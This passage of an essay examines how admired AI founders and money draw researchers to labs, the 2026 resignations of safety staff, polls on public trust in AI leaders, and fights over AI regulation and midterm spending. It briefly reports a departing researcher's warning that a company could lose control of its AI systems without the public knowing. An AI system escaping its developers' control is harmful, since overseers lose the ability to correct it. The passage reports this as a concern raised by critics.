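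A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort was graduating early to join AI labs, and that some had chosen dissertation topics to suit the labs. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy researchers leave for lab jobs. This evidence is a second-hand account of one cohort and the impressions of someone who knows the community well. Still, pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached $100 million, and it is hard to see how admiration for any founder could produce such a rush without the money.

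Money can't explain why the earliest recruits joined, though, because there was very little of it. Yudkowsky's institute could not have outbid Google for anyone in 2005. Pay also explains little about the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paid very well. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated from career profiles that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have attracted people, but so may the prospect of faster growth in its share price, and OpenAI had more employees to lose.

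Founders know that reputation helps with hiring. Sun suspects that some executives talk about safety mainly because the researchers they want care about it. If so, an admired founder can attract conscientious people to a company that won't let them change much.

Admiration for technologists also strengthens the financial motive for joining them. Sun says the AI community itself spreads the prediction that anyone without shares in AI will be left behind. People are more likely to act on that prediction if they admire those who make it. A fair test would track how applications changed when a lab changed its pay, and separately when its founder became famous or disgraced. The labs have that data but don't publish it. Until they do, money and fear of being left behind look like the better explanation for how many people are joining now, while individual writers and founders probably had more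 effect on who joined early and what they believed.

### The people who left in 2026

Jacob Coxon had a financial incentive to stay at Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. In *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Revkin (2026) reprints the post in which Coxon said that at Anthropic and another company he had researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He was therefore helping to make models more capable rather than working on their safety.

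Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon criticised his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for different faults. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his account. Evan Hubinger said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

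Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). In it, he argues that governments won't find the will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what AI companies are doing. He warns that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public ever knowing.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and was one of the company's longest-serving employees, resigned in early October after three and a half years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thinks is too dangerous for more capable AI (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wants labs to copy the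 nuclear industry's backup systems and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become too capable for it to manage.

Robinson defied his employer out of respect for older institutions, and Benton left one organisation to strengthen another. Neither fits the image of the maverick who trusts only his own judgement, and people can admire them for resigning without admiring contempt for institutions.

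Yoshua Bengio's open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who built on his work. He argues that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also rejects the claim that each company must win because only it will behave morally, since he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop.

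Bengio can offer jobs to researchers who leave. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI which is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This gives him an interest in recruiting people, but it also makes his request more practical, since a researcher with a family and a mortgage can leave more easily with another job to go to.

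### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay at a lab, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for years, chose to join a lab instead of avoiding them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was going there to help design the character of the company's Claude models. Very few jobs outside a lab offer as much influence over how a widely used AI behaves.

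Many who stay also believe that leaving would achieve nothing. Benton describes his former colleagues as feeling trapped, because they believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Sun heard the same reasoning from lab researchers, who often added that they might as well secure a financial stake. The argument could still be true, even though it is convenient for people who want to keep a very well-paid job.

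The strength of the argument depends on the person's job. When someone like Coxon, who makes models more capable, leaves a lab, he slows it down only if it struggles to replace him. If he is easy to replace, neither leaving nor staying does much good, unless he stays and uses his position to argue for caution. But when a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses protection, and it loses more the harder she is to replace.

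Departures may also leave a lab with staff who are more comfortable with the risks. If the most worried employees leave first, fewer of those who remain will raise objections or tell an outside evaluator where to look. Bengio could answer that worried employees have been inside these companies for years and the race has only sped up. He could add that their presence helps a lab hire and reassure the public.

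In the week Robinson resigned, according to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Someone at OpenAI had to write those tests, run them and report a result the company would not have wanted. Outside evaluators could take over some of that work, but for now they can examine only what a lab agrees to show them. Bengio's advice is therefore easier to accept for researchers who make models more powerful than for the people who run the tests.

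## How celebrated founders affect public trust and the law

Engineers and investors admire celebrated founders much more than the wider public does. Most young Americans distrust them on AI, and nearly a third of US adults don't know who Sam Altman is. But nobody has shown that founders caused the public's distrust of AI. Famous technologists have argued for and against regulation, but in the 2026 elections a candidate's party predicted the result better than which AI donors had paid for the adverts.

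### Whether the public admires them

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Most respondents distrusted every one of them. TechSpot gives these results:

| Leader | Company | Share who trust them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
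| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives distrust figures for five of the nine, and they match this table. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust of Altman at about 75% instead of 69%, probably by mistake.

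Founding a company seems to have made little difference. Nadella and Pichai, the two hired managers on the list, averaged 30.5%, and the seven founders averaged about 26%. Leaving out Thiel and Karp, whose company does disputed work for the Pentagon and immigration authorities, raises the founders' average to about 28%. With a sample of this size, each figure could be off by about three points.

Warning about AI didn't earn trust either. Amodei has spoken about its dangers more than most people on the list, but he came seventh. Many respondents may not have known who he was. The trust and distrust figures for Altman add up to 100%, which suggests that people with no opinion had to pick one or the other.

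A poll that offered more answer choices found less hostility. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults in April. More than half had no opinion of Altman, including 31% who were not familiar with him and 24% who viewed him neither favourably nor unfavourably. Another 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably, so about six in ten of those with an opinion disliked him.

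Most of the celebration therefore seems to come from investors, journalists, podcast audiences and people in the industry. Their admiration can still matter because they decide what to fund and where to work. Although 70% of Americans aged 18 to 34 distrust Musk, the other 30% is more than 20 million people, so even he has many potential recruits.

The young people in the CNBC poll did not share the founders' distrust of institutions, at least on AI regulation. When asked who should set the rules for AI, 40% chose the federal government and 36% an independent expert body. Only 8% thought nobody should regulate it.

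### Company reputations and the trend since 2023

A company's reputation can differ a great deal from its founder's. Axios and the Harris Poll ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th among 100 well-known companies in 2026, but in a separate poll, young adults trusted Altman more than Amodei. The polls asked different people different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that people can like a company without trusting, or even knowing, the person in charge.

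A company's reputation can also differ by party. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Since then, Donald Trump has returned to the White House and the gap has grown to 12 points. Anthropic's gap is 1 point. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so defying the government evidently didn't ruin its reputation. The ranking can't show whether the defiance helped, because people may just like Anthropic's products.

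Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Only 9% think it does more good than harm. The rise from 2025 to 2026 was larger among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Over the same year, the share of all adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share among adults under 30 fell from 30% to 20%. Of the political groups, Republicans were still the most trusting but had the largest fall, from 41% to 35%.

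Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found a sharper fall in trust. The share of respondents who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

### What might explain the distrust

None of these polls shows that founders make people distrust AI. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may come to dislike both the technology and the people selling it. Someone who dislikes billionaires may distrust AI because billionaires own it. Both would answer a pollster the same way as someone who turned against AI because of Musk's behaviour.

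The timing doesn't suggest that fame alone is to blame for public distrust of AI. Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg were already famous between 2023 and 2025, when Gallup found opinion of AI improving. Researchers could test the effect of fame better with an experiment. They could show some people a story about a famous founder ignoring a regulator and others the same story about an unknown manager, then compare how much each group trusted AI.

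Fear for jobs is the most obvious alternative explanation for the public's unease about AI. Gallup found 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Research suggests the true share is smaller, but people still act on that belief. Founders may have added to this fear by predicting job losses rather than by defying anyone, since Axios names AI executives' predictions as one source of the unease.

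A Brookings essay argues that young people's trust in AI will depend more on policy than on publicity. It points to worries in areas where the public has historically expected protection, such as the fear that AI will make people lazier and make learning harder. If this is right, replacing an unpopular founder with a charming one would do little to increase young people's trust.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive who advises President Trump on AI, instead claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation or study extreme risks. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the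 convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The funding is real, and large enough that it could well have affected what journalists and politicians talk about. The comparison with China is weak, because the two countries also differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks that the billionaires talk about. If the campaigners had created the distrust, extinction should be a more prominent part of it. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these donors, replied that it funds nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise.

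Campaigners might still have amplified existing worries. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar people who had and had not seen the campaigns, which neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt appears to have done.

### Distrust of institutions and opinions of AI

If admired founders persuade people that governments are incompetent, support for AI could rise or fall. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes two ways trust in institutions might affect that support. People may welcome AI because they trust institutions to guide it ("stewardship"), or because they distrust institutions and hope machines will be fairer or more competent than officials ("substitution").

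In provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, 57% of those who called AI either good or bad for humanity chose good. The best predictor of that answer by far was a general belief that science and technology make the world better.

Trust in institutions did not consistently predict favourable views of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, was secular, liberal about private life and had relatively little confidence in institutions. This suggests that people may see AI as a substitute for institutions they distrust. But within that group, people with more confidence in institutions were more likely to favour AI, which suggests that they may trust institutions to act as its stewards. In a model covering all the countries together, having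 more confidence in government than one's compatriots could slightly lower the predicted chance of a favourable view.

These results are exploratory. The link with institutions changed when Flanders and Nungsari defined the groups differently, while the link with optimism about science remained. The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace any institution, so it can't confirm either explanation. It also had no question about regulation, and someone can think AI is good for humanity and still want strict rules for it.

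### Whether low trust makes AI safer

Public distrust can help safety by creating demand for rules. A politician who sees that only 8% of young people want no regulation has little to gain from opposing it. A company that expects customers to doubt its promises has more reason to let outsiders test its models.

But distrust can lead to rules that miss the greatest dangers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November's elections, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Blocking a data centre may protect a town's electricity and water, but it doesn't show whether any AI model is safe, and the company may build elsewhere. Enough local bans could slow AI down as a side effect. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data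 centre capacity.

Distrust may also make true warnings less effective. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, critics suspected a marketing stunt. An executive trusted by only 24% of young adults will struggle to convince the rest that his own product is dangerous, however good his evidence. Independent evaluators could help, but only if the public trusts them more than the labs they examine.

Low trust probably helps safety where institutions can respond to it with tests and inspections, and helps much less where it leads people to dismiss every expert. In the CNBC poll, more than a third of young people wanted independent experts to write the rules, which is mildly encouraging.

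### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It aimed to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

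Famous technologists disagreed about the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it, and Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun criticised it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the most powerful models. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

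The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He also pointed out in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Celebrities took both sides, so fame doesn't explain the veto well. The companies' importance to California's economy explains it better, since a governor would worry about losing those jobs and taxes whoever ran the companies. Newsom may also have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave. A year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which relies more on disclosure and doesn't require audits.

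### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups and help China. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling ten years far too long. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

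A second attempt that autumn also failed. Quartz reported that large technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, though that figure covers all their interests, not only this ban. Despite the lobbying, the ban was defeated almost unanimously. Many Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, distrusted the technology companies as much as Democrats did, and state officials of both parties wanted to keep their own powers.

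In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order required officials to consult Sacks about which laws to target. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this is the clearest case of a technology investor's personal standing affecting policy. Sacks got further by advising one president than the companies had by lobbying Congress. He needed Trump's confidence to do this, but he didn't need to be known to the public.

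### Money in the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, a campaign group that can legally raise and spend unlimited sums, launched in August 2025 to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted Congress to override state AI laws without first setting an equivalent federal standard.

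Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Groups that favour regulation, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, supported him. Spending totalled $27 million, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect. Lasher announced that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's spending therefore did not prevent a supporter of regulation from winning the primary.

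By October, donors to Leading the Future were having doubts. The group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and an aide said Conway regretted giving it money. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, who had used the same bargaining power to restrain him that they used to bring back Altman, another of the company's founders, in 2023.

The group also drifted from its purpose. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI campaign groups changing tactics because both parties' voters had turned against the technology.

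Both sides spent money. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by groups focused on AI, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's network and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, and Amodei gave to affiliated groups. Teachers' unions, Democratic donors and technology workers paid for other campaigns. Concern about rich founders buying influence should therefore cover those who warn about AI as well as those who build it.

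### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out what he wanted Congress to require. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block a risky training run. A lab would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

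Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is plausible, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, after taking in $16.3 billion in revenue and losing $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. A law that kept out new rivals would please its future shareholders. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also want a slowdown, but that doesn't refute the charge, because leading companies often gain when they all agree to compete less.

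The details of the plan fit the charge less well. Start-ups that can't afford to train a frontier model would not have to follow rules written for frontier labs. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model and give its competitors two or three months to catch up. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to ask that the government be able to stop its training. The greater risk of capture would probably come later, when officials had to decide which tests counted and hired people from the labs to design them.

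The same charge applies to people who oppose regulation, since having no rules can greatly benefit the firms concerned. Leading the Future's donors, who invest in AI companies or run them, paid to elect lawmakers who would remove the states' rules. Sacks's background is in venture capital. Either side could still be right about what the public needs, but a financial interest isn't a reason to believe one over the other when both have one.

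Other critics complained that Amodei had asked for too little. Kokotajlo said Amodei should slow down without waiting for others: "You should lead." The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first, although he accepted that a pause by one company could not last long. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning the largest share sale in history.

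Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Musk signed that year's call for a six-month pause. Their fame helped all four get attention, but Congress did not pass a law to control frontier AI in the next three years.

### Whether fame, money or party explains the results

The November elections allow a rough comparison, because Leading the Future and Public First wanted opposite policies and both backed candidates from both parties. These are the results in the contested general-election races that Gage names:

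| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Every Democrat in the table won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever group supported them. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House that night, so most of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republicans Public First supported did almost as badly as the industry's.

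Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, went further and campaigned against candidates they associated with the AI industry. Between them they targeted ten people, including one senator whom both groups opposed, and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. The national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to prove that the campaign against him worked.

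Money may matter more when the candidates belong to the same party, but the evidence is mixed even there. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent heavily against him, but his supporters spent heavily too. Wiener won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, which in October gave $3 million to a group backing him, but he was already well known in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in Illinois's Democratic primaries in March. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first 12 competitive general-election races to be called. Her total includes a lot of cryptocurrency money, so it doesn't show the effect of AI donors alone.

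Few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll before the election, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to Hashim and colleagues. An exit poll found that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Both results make sense if AI added to worries about jobs, electricity bills and powerful companies. Chow (2026) gives the issue more weight in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, arguing that anger about data centres helped shape several important races.

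The data centre measures are better evidence of what voters thought about the industry, because they had no party labels. Voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. Its losses in the other votes are hard to explain by party alone, and no founder's popularity was enough to prevent them.

Party politics best explains the congressional results, but not the earlier fights over legislation. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature had passed it, and senators of both parties rejected the ban on state laws. Economic interests explain the veto better, and the wish to protect state powers helps explain the Senate vote. Fame alone seems to matter least. It gets people a hearing, but in most of these disputes their opponents were famous too.

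Party politics will also shape AI legislation. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party should not wait until the 2028 presidential election to legislate. She has already proposed a frontier AI bill with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill early next year, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and less power to override state laws.

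Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives for an override. Without those votes, the bill's passage into law will depend on whether Trump listens to Sacks.
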